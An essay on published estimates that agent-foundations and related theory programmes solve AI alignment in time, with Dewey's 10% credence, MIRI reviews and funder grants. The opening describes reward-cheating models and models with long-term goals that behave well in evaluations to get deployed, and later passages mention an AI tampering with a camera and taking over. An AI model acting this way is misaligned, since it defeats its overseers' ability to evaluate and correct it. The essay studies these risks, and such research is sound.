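# Estimates of the chance that agent-foundations theory solves alignment in time

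## What the theory programmes attempt and what "in time" means

AI alignment is the problem of building artificial intelligence systems that reliably do what people want, including systems more capable than their builders. Developers today shape a model's behaviour mostly by training, in which they set it tasks, reward good results and penalise bad ones. This selects for whatever scores well, and a model can score well for bad reasons. In *Returning to ARC*, Christiano (2026) worries about models that care only about reward and learn to cheat without getting caught, and about models with long-term goals of their own that would behave well in every evaluation so that people deploy them. During training, either could look just like the model the developer wanted. Christiano argues that if such a system became powerful enough, people might never regain control of it.

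Most alignment research is experimental. A minority of researchers hope for a mathematical theory, either of agents in general or of how neural networks behave, that would make advanced AI safe before anyone builds it. The part of this work called agent foundations seeks a mathematical account of what agents are and how they should reason, decide and hold goals. Proponents, funders and critics have all estimated the chance that this theoretical work will succeed in time. Most of their figures are not comparable, because each depends on which programme the forecaster had in mind, what they counted as success, and what they assumed.

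The case for theory goes back to an agenda from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where agent foundations began. In *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, Soares and Fallenstein (2014) argued that testing is not enough when a system can find solutions its designers never imagined. They cited a search algorithm that was supposed to make an oscillator but instead turned the tracks of a circuit board into a makeshift radio, which picked up signals from nearby computers. They used computer chess to illustrate what theory can do. In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe argued that no mechanism could play chess, because no move follows necessarily from the position on the board. In 1950 Claude Shannon described an ideal player that searches the whole tree of possible moves. No machine can search that tree, but a programmer who understands the ideal knows what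 a practical method should approximate. Soares and Fallenstein wanted a similar ideal for intelligence in general.

### Four programmes

MIRI called the core of its work highly reliable agent design (HRAD). The aim was a complete, principled description of reasoning and decision-making. The usual models of rational choice place the agent outside the world it acts on, but a real AI system is a physical part of that world. It has to fit its model of the world inside itself, and it or others can modify its parts. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) surveys the problems this causes for the standard mathematics. If MIRI's programme succeeded, designers would know exactly what problem an intelligent system is meant to solve, and would have the concepts to explain why a practical design should solve it.

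One item on MIRI's list is logical uncertainty, such as not knowing the 87,653rd digit of π when one has a program that computes it but has not run it. Probability theory has good rules for uncertainty about coin tosses but none for this kind. Its laws require that if A implies B, then B is at least as probable as A. If the digit is in fact a 7, then "1 + 1 = 2" logically implies that it is a 7, so a perfect Bayesian reasoner must be as sure of the digit as of 1 + 1 = 2. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) presents an algorithm that assigns more sensible probabilities. It treats them as prices in a market where a share in a mathematical statement pays $1 if the statement is true, and it sets prices so that no efficiently computable trading strategy with limited risk can make unlimited profits. An algorithm that meets this criterion learns, among many other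 things, to give about 10% to "the nth digit of π is a 7" for large n, provided late digits are hard to predict. But the algorithm uses computing power inefficiently, and its guarantees hold only in the long run, with poor bounds on how long that is. Garrabrant and colleagues call it "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical". The theory-practice gap is the work that remains between a correct theory and one that people can use on real systems.

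John Wentworth's programme rests on natural abstraction, the hypothesis that many different minds trained in the same world come to use much the same concepts. In *The Plan*, Wentworth (2023) hopes for a "grand theorem" showing that structures inside a trained or evolved system tend to match natural abstractions in its surroundings. Researchers would then know which parts of a network to read as concepts and how to translate them into human ones. They could look for a good goal among the AI's own concepts and rewrite the network to pursue it, which Wentworth calls retargeting the search. This last step requires the network to contain a general-purpose search, and he leaves open whether it would. Wentworth and Lorell (2025) develop part of the mathematics in *Natural Latents*. They consider two agents who predict the same observations but explain them with different hidden variables. They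 prove that the first agent's variable is guaranteed to be a function of the second's, whatever the second's is, exactly when separate parts of the world are independent of each other given the first agent's variable and each part alone is enough to fix that variable's value. Not every set of observations has such a variable, but temperature is one for a gas at equilibrium. Every chunk of the gas has the same temperature, and once an observer knows it, the detailed state of one chunk gives no further information about a distant one.

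Vanessa Kosoy's learning-theoretic agenda also seeks a general mathematical theory of agents, using learning theory and computational complexity. It starts from AIXI, Marcus Hutter's idealised agent, which considers every computable world, favours the simple ones and acts to maximise expected reward. No computer can run AIXI, its goals concern only its own observations, and nothing guarantees that it does well in the particular world it inhabits. In *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda*, Kosoy (2023) aims for a theory that fixes these faults and does for alignment what theory does for cryptography. Researchers could then prove that a given AI design is aligned under stated assumptions. They would still have to worry about the assumptions, just as a provably secure protocol does not protect someone who uses their birthday as a password. Kosoy states the same aim in *Mathematical theory of bounded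 learning agents*, a proposal to hire a third researcher for her group, the Computational Rational Agents Laboratory. The programme is small but active, and Kosoy announced two new papers in 2025.

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which Paul Christiano founded in 2021, studies neural networks rather than agents as such. ARC says it aims to explain formally how networks produce their behaviour. One motive is the problem of eliciting latent knowledge (ELK), which is how to get an AI to report what it knows rather than what a human would believe. A network may predict that a camera will show a smiling face because a person is standing there or because someone will tamper with the camera, and the predicted picture is the same in both cases. ARC's tool is the heuristic argument, which is formal but open to revision. It estimates a quantity, such as how often a network misbehaves, from the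 structure of the computation rather than from samples. ARC's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026) illustrates the difference by estimating what share of the numbers below 2³⁰ have an even number of prime factors. Someone who samples 1,000 of them and finds 520 will answer 52%. ARC's kind of estimator presumes that even and odd are equally common and that one number's result carries no information about another's. It corrects the total only for the 1,000 numbers it has checked, so its answer stays almost exactly at 50% until someone supplies a structural reason to change it. This rule avoids assuming that unexamined behaviour resembles examined behaviour, because a deceptive model would exploit that assumption. With a good enough estimator, ARC would estimate a model's chance of causing a catastrophe without waiting to see one, and train the model until the estimate was acceptably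 small.

### What would count as success

Each of these programmes could be of some use without reaching its final goal, so a forecaster has to decide what counts as success. Rice and Manheim (2022), in *Arguments about Highly Reliable Agent Designs as a Useful Path*, sorted the arguments for HRAD by how much they promise. The most modest is that the research yields something of value for safety, though not necessarily more than other research does. A bolder argument, which MIRI staff call deconfusion, is that people must become less confused about agency before they can align any AI, whether or not a precise theory results. The next argument is for precise specification, a theory exact enough to build at least one aligned AI from the ground up. The most demanding is for prediction, a theory that people could use to predict roughly what any AI will do, including an opaque network that somebody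 else trained. Rice and Manheim found no one at MIRI arguing for prediction, though critics have attributed that argument to MIRI staff and Wentworth has endorsed it. One person could consistently give 60% to the modest claim and 1% to prediction.

Christiano made a similar distinction for ARC in *Can we efficiently explain model behaviors?* (2022). By his definition, a decisive solution would state robust assumptions about machine learning, prove that a method has certain properties under them, and argue convincingly that those properties remove the existing reasons to fear that AI will deliberately disempower humanity. He thought such solutions were plausible but expected most of ARC's impact to come from elsewhere. If ARC could define what counts as an explanation of a network's behaviour but could not always find one, interpretability researchers would still gain a precise goal and a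 way to measure progress towards it.

Christiano's 2026 forecast defines success differently again. ARC must be able to find explanations for trained models automatically and efficiently, including for models trained on real-world data, and use them to answer questions that sampling cannot. He is confident that this would greatly reduce the risk of an AI takeover, but that is a separate claim. One could accept his probability for the mathematics and still doubt that success would reduce the risk so much.

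### Three factors and a deadline

For a theory to solve alignment in time, it has to mature before transformative AI, meaning AI powerful enough to change the world on the scale of the industrial revolution. It has to apply to the systems that companies actually build, and developers have to use it. Write M for "the theory matures in time", A for "it applies" and U for "developers use it". Then

P(M and A and U) = P(M) × P(A | M) × P(U | M and A),

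where the upright bar means "given that". A credence is a degree of belief stated as a probability, and the second and third terms are conditional credences, which hold only if the stated condition does. The condition can matter a good deal. A theory is likelier to mature in time if AI develops slowly, and slow development also leaves more room for AI to stop resembling today's networks. So the chance that a theory applies, given that it matured in time, need not equal the chance that it would apply to a system built next year.

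Suppose, using invented numbers, that a forecaster gives the theory a 30% chance of maturing in time. If it does, she gives it a 20% chance of applying to real systems, and if it applies, a 50% chance that developers use it. The chance of all three is 0.3 × 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.03, or 3%.

Suppose three people interview her. The first asks how likely the theory is to apply to real AI if it matures in time, and she answers 20%. The second asks how likely it is, on the same condition, that the theory applies and developers use it, and she answers 10%. The third asks how likely theory is to solve alignment in time, and she answers 3%. Her answers are consistent, but listing all three as the "chance that theory works" would make her look confused. The 10% is also ambiguous, because someone else could start from the same 20% and halve it on the grounds that other research might solve alignment anyway.

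Whether a theory matures in time depends as much on when the forecaster expects transformative AI as on the mathematics. When Soares and Fallenstein wrote, they could treat smarter-than-human AI as likely to be decades away. In 2023, Kosoy was "fairly optimistic" that her agenda leads to a solution, but found it much harder to say whether the solution would come in time. People also set the deadline at different events. Christiano's deadline is the point at which broadly superhuman AI makes ARC's own work obsolete, which could come some time after AI has begun to transform the economy.

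A theory that only says how to build one safe agent from the ground up is no use to a company that trains large neural networks unless the company abandons its methods. Nearly all the difficulty then lies in getting developers to switch. A theory that can predict any agent would apply to whatever the company builds, but it is far harder to find. ARC aims at networks as developers already train them, so developers would mainly face an extra cost, the alignment tax, which ARC hopes to keep manageable. Critics of HRAD have concentrated on applicability. Rice and Manheim report that Rohin Shah doubted MIRI's theories would ever be precise enough to build on. Daniel Dewey, of the funder Open Philanthropy, thought that even good axiomatic descriptions might be too demanding to use on any practical system.

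Multiplying factors along a single route gives a lower bound on the chance that theory helps, because every added step lowers the answer and alternative routes are left out. Rice and Manheim avoid this by writing the case for HRAD as a logical formula with "or" as well as "and". An imprecise theory might help by itself, a precise theory might exist and also help, or a theory might predict arbitrary agents. Like the product above, their formula separates "a precise theory can be found" from "it can be used to help align AI", but it contains no dates.

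If each of the four programmes has the illustrative 3% chance of success and their outcomes are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.97⁴, or about 11%. If they all succeed or fail together, it is 3%. Some dependence is certain, since all four face the same deadline and need the same few companies to adopt their results. But they rely on different technical assumptions. ARC might learn to explain networks even if no elegant theory of agents exists. The chance that theory in general succeeds is therefore at least as high as the chance for MIRI's work, but a low figure for MIRI gives little idea of how much higher it should be.

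### Whether the theory was needed

Even a theory that matures, applies and finds users might change nothing, because ordinary methods would have kept AI safe without it. Forecasters disagree about whether the theory is needed at least as much as about whether it works. On all the bolder arguments that Rice and Manheim collected for HRAD, alignment is hopeless without the theory, so any theory that works was also needed. Christiano sees ARC's work as a backup plan, because he puts the chance that existing methods for alignment and control break down before broadly superhuman AI at 20–30%. Wentworth is more pessimistic about the obvious methods. He gives roughly 10% to "alignment by default", the hope that developers can simply reward networks for good behaviour and fix problems as they appear. That figure is close to the chance that nobody needs his programme, not the chance that it succeeds.

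In the invented example, suppose the forecaster who gave 3% also sees a 25% chance that everything else fails. If the two were independent, the chance that theory succeeds and is needed would be 0.03 × 0.25, or 0.75%. Independence is also doubtful here. A long run-up to transformative AI gives theorists time to finish and everyone else time to improve the ordinary methods. On the other hand, visible failures of the ordinary methods might bring money and people into theory.

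The need for a theory is also a matter of degree. Christiano wrote in a reply to readers that by "break down" he meant developers could no longer get competitive work out of an AI without the AI taking over. In the other 70–80% of cases the methods could work in principle, but he thinks AI might still take over because developers apply them badly. Where the methods fail, people might find new ones or agree not to build what they cannot control. So a theory could prevent a disaster that better use of existing methods would also have prevented, and it is unclear whether such a theory counts as needed.

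One way around the difficulty is to estimate how much the work reduces the risk. Christiano gives ARC about a 10% chance of reaching its most ambitious goals in time, and he expects its work over the next few years to cut the risk of takeover from, for example, 20% to 19.6%. Reading the 10% as the share of the risk that ARC removes would imply a fall of two percentage points, five times what he expects.

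### Inside and outside views

People who agree on every definition can still reach different estimates because they reason from different evidence. An inside view is a forecast from the details of one's own project. Kosoy gave one when she wrote that progress per hour of work had been pretty good and that no obstacle so far had cast doubt on the whole endeavour. An outside view adjusts such a forecast for how similar projects usually turn out, so it depends on which projects count as similar. Soares and Fallenstein use Shannon's work on chess as their comparison. Dewey chose AIXI and Solomonoff induction, an older theory of ideal prediction. Both are close in spirit to HRAD, but he judged neither to be of much use on real AI systems.

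In mathematics and physics, people have eventually explained almost every surprising result of a computation. Christiano takes this as grounds for thinking that neural networks have explanations too, but he is much less sure that anyone can find them with reasonable effort. His caution seems right, because mathematicians and physicists have often had decades or longer to find explanations. Their record is decent evidence that explanations exist, but it tells us little about how many will be found by a given year.

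## A funder's 10 percent, and how funders have judged theory since

Dewey compared HRAD with AIXI while working out how much funding HRAD deserved from Open Philanthropy, where he led technical AI safety. Open Philanthropy had given MIRI a grant in 2016 despite strong reservations about its research. *My current thoughts on MIRI's "highly reliable agent design" work* (Dewey, 2017) explained those reservations and attached four credences to them. Dewey expected some of his claims to prove miscalibrated, but preferred to publish a clear statement of his views at the time that others could criticise.

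| Credence | Claim | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| "25%?" | HRAD will be applicable to advanced AI | None stated |
| About 20% | HRAD would significantly help researchers build aligned AI around the time advanced AI becomes possible | HRAD reaches "a high level of maturity", and people do relatively little other alignment research |
| "75%?" | Other research, especially "learning to reason from humans", looks more promising than HRAD | None stated |
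| About 10% | HRAD would be very helpful | HRAD reaches a high level of maturity, and people also do other alignment research |

The 25% and the 75% appear only in section headings, with their question marks. Dewey called the 10% the "decision-relevant credence".

### How Dewey got from 25% to 10%

Dewey accepted much of MIRI's argument. He agreed that with some advanced systems there will be a point after which nobody can intervene, and that some plausible design mistakes would be catastrophic. He also agreed that people should be very worried about an advanced AI unless they have a description of what it is doing that makes them confident in it, but he doubted that HRAD would supply one.

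Dewey's main reason was the lack of a precedent. HRAD aims at complete axiomatic descriptions, which are sets of axioms that fully describe some aspect of reasoning and are chosen because the axioms, or their consequences, are desirable in themselves. Dewey had found no case in which anyone used such a description to predict, explain or fix a problem in an AI system, or to design a system that avoided one. He thought that if the approach were promising, some early results should already apply to existing systems. Two accomplished machine learning researchers had told him that AIXI inspired their work, but MIRI was hoping for much more than inspiration. He acknowledged that perhaps nobody had tried hard enough, and he thought serious attempts were most likely to raise his estimate.

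He also suspected that HRAD's concepts might apply to neural networks without helping anyone understand them. For example, one might in theory describe a network that learns to predict its next input as an approximation of Solomonoff induction, but knowing this might not help an engineer work out how the network could fail. A large part of Dewey's credence came from the possibility that advanced AI would not look much like the AI of 2017. Companies have since built their most capable systems out of neural networks, so by his reasoning that part should have shrunk.

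The step down to 20% reflects HRAD's lack of strong advocates among AI researchers, including those who took the risks seriously. Dewey knew that such evidence can mislead, because few professional philosophers had taken up MIRI's work on decision theory, which he was fairly sure was a very significant step forward for philosophy. He blamed social dynamics and poor communication for that, but he thought HRAD's case was different. A few philosophers who had seriously evaluated the decision theory thought highly of it, whereas he knew of no comparable group of AI researchers who had seriously evaluated HRAD and thought highly of it. AI researchers had also shown much more interest in other topics that MIRI proposed, such as how to design systems that let people correct them.

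Dewey then halved the 20% because other research might make HRAD unnecessary. Drawing heavily on Christiano's writing, he had in mind systems that learn to reason in steps that match human demonstrations or that people approve of. Such a system could make a very harmful decision only through a series of steps that people endorse. Even a vague model of human judgement would be enough for it to tell that people do not want to be killed, and a system with a roughly correct model would ask its users what to do and would not manipulate them. It could also check in with people when it was unsure or when the stakes were high. If the lack of a deeper theory turned out to be dangerous, Dewey expected at least some warning failures in weaker systems, which researchers could trace to the missing theory.

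He had three reasons for not going above 75%. Aligning a system much more powerful than a human might be significantly harder with learned rules of reasoning than with formal ones. Learning from humans might not be reliable without parts of HRAD, such as logical uncertainty. Few people had worked on the idea yet, so it could have problems nobody had noticed.

Dewey did not present a calculation for his 10%. It is a judgement informed by his other figures, and it cannot be calculated from them. If 75% were the chance that other research leaves HRAD nothing to do, and if this were independent of whether HRAD works, the final figure would be 0.2 × 0.25, or 5%. But Dewey attached the 75% to a looser claim, and a line of research can be less promising than another and still be useful.

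### MIRI's optimism as evidence

One of Dewey's reasons was his respect for the judgement of MIRI's researchers, whom he had talked with for five years. MIRI had also been among the first to set out the case that AI could threaten humanity's survival. Some of its staff were far more optimistic about HRAD than he was, and he thought it would be incorrect to put the chance that their views were closer to the truth than his as low as 1%.

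This 1% concerns who is right about HRAD, not whether HRAD will succeed. But the two are connected, because Dewey wrote that MIRI's optimism significantly raised the lowest credence he was willing to give. To use invented numbers, if he gave MIRI a 10% chance of being right, and mature HRAD a 70% chance of being very helpful if MIRI is right, that possibility alone would add seven percentage points to his estimate, however weak he found the technical case. Someone who trusts MIRI's judgement less could agree with all of Dewey's technical arguments and end up well below 10%.

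### What the 10% leaves out

Dewey's 10% assumes that HRAD has already matured. Maturing is the first of the three factors in the chance of success in time, and he gave no probability for it. His figure is also for significant help, which is less than a solution to alignment. So 10% is the highest chance he could consistently have given to HRAD solving alignment in time, and his estimate would have been lower unless he was certain that the theory would mature.

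Dewey's condition is easy to overlook. A reader named Eli, for example, commented under the post that Dewey gave the topic "a 10% chance of being instrumental to an existential win", which turns a conditional credence about usefulness into an unconditional one about saving the world.

### The 2016 review

Much of Dewey's evidence about expert opinion came from a review that Open Philanthropy had organised the year before. MIRI submitted five results from the previous 18 months that it considered particularly noteworthy. Four were about logical uncertainty, and one was about how a program can reason reliably about programs like itself. MIRI favoured work by newer staff because Open Philanthropy had asked it to, partly to learn whether further hires would be worthwhile.

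Two of Open Philanthropy's four technical advisers (Christiano, Jacob Steinhardt, Christopher Olah and Dario Amodei) read each of the four written papers. Seven computer science professors and one graduate student also reviewed the papers. MIRI had not yet written up the fifth result, logical induction, and wanted to keep it confidential. Only Dewey and Christiano reviewed it, after seeing a presentation. Dewey separately spent about 100 hours trying to understand the agenda, and the advisers and grant-makers then met for a day to compare impressions.

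Open Philanthropy concluded that MIRI had made relatively limited progress and that its agenda had little potential to reduce AI risk compared with other research the funder might support. It compared MIRI's total output to what an intelligent but unsupervised graduate student might produce in one to three years. The advisers agreed strongly that the work was especially unlikely to be useful if deep learning led to transformative AI within 20 years. But Open Philanthropy called its judgment of the agenda's potential "particularly tentative", and some advisers thought versions of the programme could have significant value if MIRI pursued them effectively.

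The individual verdicts in Open Philanthropy's *Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent Papers from MIRI’s Agent Foundations Research Agenda* (2016) varied widely. One paper described software that lets a theorem prover reason about its own proofs. Its external reviewer guessed that about 20 people in the world had the background to begin such a project, and called the results an important milestone. A second paper covered learning to make predictions when outcomes arrive after unlimited delays. One external reviewer thought a competent graduate student could derive its main results in a day or two, and another found gaps in its proofs. A third proposed a standard for assigning probabilities to mathematical statements. A reviewer objected that its algorithm's running time grows double-exponentially, and that someone who has to decide soon has no assurance that the early answers are any good.

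Open Philanthropy asked the external academics to judge the work's novelty, technical quality, difficulty and contribution to the theory of reasoning, but not whether it would make AI safer. Only the advisers compared the papers with other safety research. Of their four published reviews, one rated the work about as promising as other proposals and one rated it "less promising than usual". The other two were undecided between that rating and "no special claim to relevance". So the evidence against HRAD's usefulness came from a few people, and Dewey called the advisers' assessment probably his biggest single data point about expert opinion.

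A reader commented on Dewey's post that the four advisers might share a blind spot, because each either had a background in machine learning or favoured an approach to alignment that uses it. Another replied that nobody outside MIRI knew its work better than Christiano, who had started out pursuing MIRI's approach. Open Philanthropy noted that Christiano had thought about these topics the longest and tended to be the most optimistic of the advisers about MIRI's work. One expert's optimism is weak evidence, but it fits MIRI's complaint that its research is hard to appreciate without years of context.

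### MIRI's replies

MIRI had warned that reviewers were unlikely to be impressed whether or not it had made substantial progress. In *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project’s Anonymized Reviews*, Soares (2016) published the forecasts he had sent in beforehand. For the paper on delayed outcomes, he gave a 35% chance that an external reviewer would call it bad, 57% for "meh" and 8% for good. He gave the theorem-proving paper a 10% chance of being called good, which was too pessimistic. He had also written that he would be quite surprised if anyone called the result on delayed outcomes incorrect. After the reviewer pointed out the gaps in its proofs, Soares conceded that the proof was a bit lax, and MIRI published clarifications.

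If lukewarm reviews were likely whether or not MIRI had made progress, they are weak evidence about whether it had. They would be no evidence only if they were equally likely in both cases, which is a stronger claim. The warning also did not show that MIRI had made progress, so Open Philanthropy still needed another way to tell.

Soares defended two of the papers more specifically, though he agreed that neither was particularly compelling on its own. One showed how to assign probabilities that respect logical relations between statements, and the other showed how to learn from statistical patterns, such as the frequencies of digits in π. The simple methods for doing each turned out to be incompatible, and the attempt to combine their advantages led to logical induction. The external reviewers could not see that result when they judged the two papers.

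Eliezer Yudkowsky, a senior researcher at MIRI, questioned the standard itself in an email that Soares attached. He expected that any technique people could use in a real AI would have a simple core, and that reviewers would think they could have come up with it themselves. He wrote that where MIRI's solutions looked hard, its researchers were still "flailing around". If he was right, reviewers who mark a paper down for easy mathematics may be penalising useful progress. But many easy results are unimportant, and outsiders can't use his view to tell which ones matter.

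Soares thought that he and the advisers disagreed about how hard alignment would be without a principled understanding of the first smarter-than-human systems, not about how likely people were to have that understanding by default. He also thought basic research could change which kind of AI came first more easily than they believed. This second difference bears on Dewey's 25%, because Dewey was mostly asking whether HRAD would fit the systems that people were going to build anyway, while Soares hoped that a good theory would lead them to build different ones.

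When Dewey's post appeared, Soares replied in the comments that it gave a decent summary of MIRI's reasons. He worried about early design choices that look small, and compared them to the 1970s decision to mark the end of a string in C with a special character instead of storing its length, a choice that was still causing security holes decades later. He did not think advanced AI needed to be free of bugs or literally proven safe. He thought AIXI had limited influence partly because it combined ideas the field already used, and he preferred to compare HRAD with the work of Shannon, Turing and Bayes. He did not give a probability of his own.

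The comments also challenged the 75%. One reader suspected that Christiano's approach looked better than MIRI's only because fewer people had criticised it. Christiano accepted the basic point but answered that his proposals were concrete enough to criticise, down to pseudocode and code, and that many of the problems people found in them would eventually affect MIRI's approach too. For example, both Solomonoff induction and logical induction have reliability problems much like those of machine learning. If he is right, objections to his approach favour HRAD less than they seem to, because they lower the chances of both approaches.

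### Why a 10% chance could justify a grant

Dewey considered more than his 10% estimate in judging how much money HRAD should get. He expected most of the value of Open Philanthropy's technical AI safety spending at the time to come from increasing the number of people who understood both machine learning and its risks. HRAD did less for this than other research because so few AI researchers were interested in it. But hardly anyone else was likely to fund HRAD, so a grant could make a real difference if the work turned out to matter. MIRI could also use money immediately, while other safety projects often needed a lot of the funder's own staff time.

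An invented example shows why neglect matters. Suppose a grant would raise HRAD's chance of maturing from 20% to 30%, and mature HRAD has a 10% chance of being very helpful. The grant then adds one percentage point to the chance that HRAD matures and helps. Suppose the same money would add only half a point to the chance that a popular, well-funded line of research succeeds, raising it from 50% to 50.5%. HRAD is then the better use of the money, even though it is much less likely to succeed. Dewey made no such calculation, and its result depends heavily on how much a grant speeds up the theory, which is very hard to estimate.

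He also wanted to keep learning about HRAD, so he favoured enough support to gather evidence about whether it applies to advanced AI, to let other AI researchers come across it, and to make it reasonably likely that people would find out if it was more important than it seemed. He thought MIRI was already about the right size for this and was ambivalent about funding its growth. Eli thought that even a 10% chance justified putting everyone available on the problem. They disagree partly because Eli's 10% leaves out the condition that someone finishes HRAD. A 10% chance that HRAD would avert a catastrophe would justify far more money than a 10% chance that it would be helpful once finished.

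### What Open Philanthropy paid MIRI

| Year | Grant | Average per year | Main reasons for the size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | $500,000 | $500,000 | Strong reservations about the research, but other reasons to support MIRI |
| 2017 | $3,750,000 over three years | $1,250,000 | A very positive review of logical induction, and less concern about what a large grant would signal |
| 2019 | $2,652,500 over two years, on top of the 2017 grant | About $1,330,000 | A committee's combined judgement |
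| 2020 | $7,703,750 over two years | About $3,850,000 | A committee's combined judgement |

In 2016, Open Philanthropy considered giving MIRI about $1.5 million a year for two years, enough to hire four to six more full-time researchers. It decided against this mainly because it doubted the research. It felt it could make a case for any amount from nothing to $1.5 million a year, and it chose the one that would best signal its attitude. Some reasons for giving anything were unrelated to whether HRAD would work, including MIRI's early role in explaining the alignment problem and the time its staff had spent on the review. Open Philanthropy also warned that without a stronger case for the research, it was unlikely to keep renewing its support two or three years later.

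Part of that case arrived sooner than expected. Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute General Support 2017* (2017) reports that a machine learning researcher interested in AI safety reviewed logical induction very positively. At least one of the funder's close advisers, and the machine learning community generally, considered this researcher outstanding. Open Philanthropy had not previously found anyone with comparable credentials who was as excited about MIRI's technical work. On balance, its advisers' opinions still left it sceptical that the research was valuable, but it now saw a much more robust case that MIRI's work had "a nontrivial chance of turning out to be extremely valuable". It raised its annual funding to two and a half times the earlier sum and aimed to cover about half of MIRI's budget.

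Open Philanthropy made this grant in October 2017, a few months after Dewey published his 10% estimate. The two are compatible, since 10% is a nontrivial chance. The review was favorable about the quality of the mathematics, but Dewey had mainly doubted whether such mathematics would apply to real systems, and even an excellent theorem about ideal reasoning could do little to reduce that doubt. Open Philanthropy had also made several more grants in AI safety by then, so it worried less that a large one would look like a special endorsement of MIRI.

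In 2019 Open Philanthropy wrote that its view of the basic pros and cons of supporting MIRI had changed little, and that it had based the size of the grant on the combined judgements of its committee for effective altruism support. It gave the same explanation for its much larger grant in 2020. About $1.46 million of the 2020 grant came from a new partnership with Ben Delo, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency exchange BitMEX. MIRI (2020) calculated that this grant and the money still due from the 2019 grant would together provide $4.38 million a year in 2020 and 2021, roughly 60% of its predicted budgets for those years.

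Annual support had therefore grown almost ninefold in four years, while the funder's published assessment of the research had changed only once, in 2017. The increase is not evidence that the funder gave HRAD higher odds, because all the grants were for MIRI as a whole. MIRI had begun a second research agenda on machine learning in 2016 and also ran workshops and a summer fellowship.

### Theory in later funding programmes

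Funders have since tended to support theory as one part of a broad portfolio. In 2025 Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, invited proposals for technical AI safety research and expected to spend roughly $40 million over five months. *Open Philanthropy Technical AI Safety RFP* (2025) lists a group of topics called "Trust from first principles". One is estimating rare misbehaviour from a model's internal workings, which ARC also wants to do with heuristic arguments. Another is the theoretical study of inductive biases, the kinds of solution a training method tends to favour. The funder also invited work on conceptual clarity about the risks from powerful AI and "new moonshots for aligning superintelligence".

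Open Philanthropy's *TAIS RFP* (2025), a guide to the 21 areas, marks the funder's favourites with a star and those where proposals face a high bar with a dagger. Several starred areas involve experiments on language models, such as searching for inputs that make a model break its developer's rules, or planting hidden misbehaviour in a model to test whether safety methods can find it. The marks show what the funder most wanted to pay for, which is different from what it thought most likely to succeed. A funder could favour an area because good projects are ready to start, or give a neglected one a small sum despite poor odds, as Dewey recommended for HRAD.

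The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) started the Alignment Project in July 2025 with more than £15 million from a coalition of governments, companies and philanthropists. For comparison, Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* (2025) estimated that Open Philanthropy had given around $12 million to technical alignment and oversight projects the year before. AISI's chief scientist, Geoffrey Irving, said at the launch that progress on alignment was "not happening fast enough" compared with the development of AI.

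Theory is prominent among the project's research priorities. My Research Connect's *AISI Alignment Project* lists them from most theoretical to most empirical, starting with information theory and cryptography, then computational complexity, then economic and game theory. Learning theory comes a little further down. Kosoy's agenda draws on both complexity theory and learning theory. But AISI's list covers any use of these fields that might make AI safer, and most such uses don't require a general theory of agents.

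AISI announced the first grants in February 2026 in *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*, having chosen the 60 from more than 800 applications. By then the total funding had grown to £27 million, including £5.6 million from OpenAI. AISI gave three examples of the projects. Economists at Yale and MIT are applying the theory of incentives and information to the control of AI systems. LawZero, a non-profit that Yoshua Bengio founded, is building a system in which one component proposes hypotheses and another checks them. Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli at Stanford are working on a training method whose behaviour should follow a known probability distribution, which would make it easier to predict what kind of model the training will produce.

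The Stanford project starts from theory, but the researchers will also test the method at a meaningful scale and see whether its predictability gives them any practical control over training. In 2017 Dewey complained that nobody seemed to have used an HRAD-style description on a working AI system, and said that attempts to do so would be very informative. A grant that funds both the theory and the test can produce that kind of evidence within a few years, even if the results are disappointing.

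AISI assessed applications for relevance, feasibility, innovation, actionability and the team's ability. Its announcement gives no probability that any project, or theory in general, will succeed. A funder can choose between proposals by ranking them, but the odds of success become more important when it has to decide how much to spend on alignment theory as a whole, or whether to keep paying for a programme that has yet to show results. AISI had planned to open another round in summer 2026, but it later closed applications and wrote on the page for *The Alignment Project* that it was unlikely to run a similar programme that year.

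## How MIRI came to think success very unlikely

The MIRI staff whose optimism had impressed Dewey rarely put numbers on it. In 2016, shortly after logical induction came out, a reader asked what chance of success MIRI gave itself, and Soares, then its executive director, came close to giving a number. He guessed that humanity as a whole had a fairly low probability of success, with wide error bars. He did not think MIRI had "stellar" odds of ensuring that the first designs for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with the full range of human abilities, would be easy to align, but he was comfortable saying that the odds were higher than 1%.

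The reader had asked because people at MIRI had once spoken of a "medium" probability of success. Soares said the phrase probably came from old arguments about whether to act on tiny probabilities, like the chance of winning a lottery. By that standard, 1% and 10% both count as medium. So MIRI's optimism was compatible with expecting to fail, and with Dewey's 10% estimate, which was conditional on HRAD maturing.

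Soares had some reason to be encouraged. In an earlier session he had named five open problems, including reasoning under logical uncertainty, and said he would be thrilled by serious progress on any of them within five years. Logical induction came soon after, and he counted it as serious progress on two of the five, perhaps three.

### What MIRI staff expected in 2019

In 2017 MIRI began a new line of research and kept most of it secret. Its leaders wanted a practical foundation for AI that did not rely on gradient descent, which trains neural networks by adjusting them a little at a time to reduce their errors. Buck Shlegeris, who worked on this research, took questions from the public in November 2019.

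In *I'm Buck Shlegeris, I do research and outreach at MIRI, AMA*, Shlegeris gave his own views, not MIRI's. When asked whether people would solve the alignment problem before "crunch time", he gave no probability and doubted that "solving" clearly described the goal. He compared it to launching a rocket to the moon, where the interesting question is whether the rocket gets there. He was unsure whether he would bet for or against misaligned AI causing human extinction within 100 years.

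He argued for MIRI's approach mostly by criticizing the alternative, ordinary machine learning. He expected it to produce systems that nobody could interpret and whose goals might shift as they improved themselves. He thought the only hope was for people to understand much more clearly what they were doing when they built such systems. A reader pointed out that arguing that the usual approach would fail is different from describing another approach and explaining why it could work.

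Shlegeris said he had joined MIRI without a strong view of his own about why its research made sense, largely because Soares and Yudkowsky impressed him and he had skills they needed. He often wondered whether the research directions were any good. He also thought that by engaging less with critics MIRI was probably raising the chance that it was "barking completely up the wrong tree", though he considered this a gamble worth taking. Dewey treated MIRI's optimism as evidence, but if other employees reasoned as Shlegeris did, the optimism of a dozen people may have rested on the judgement of two or three.

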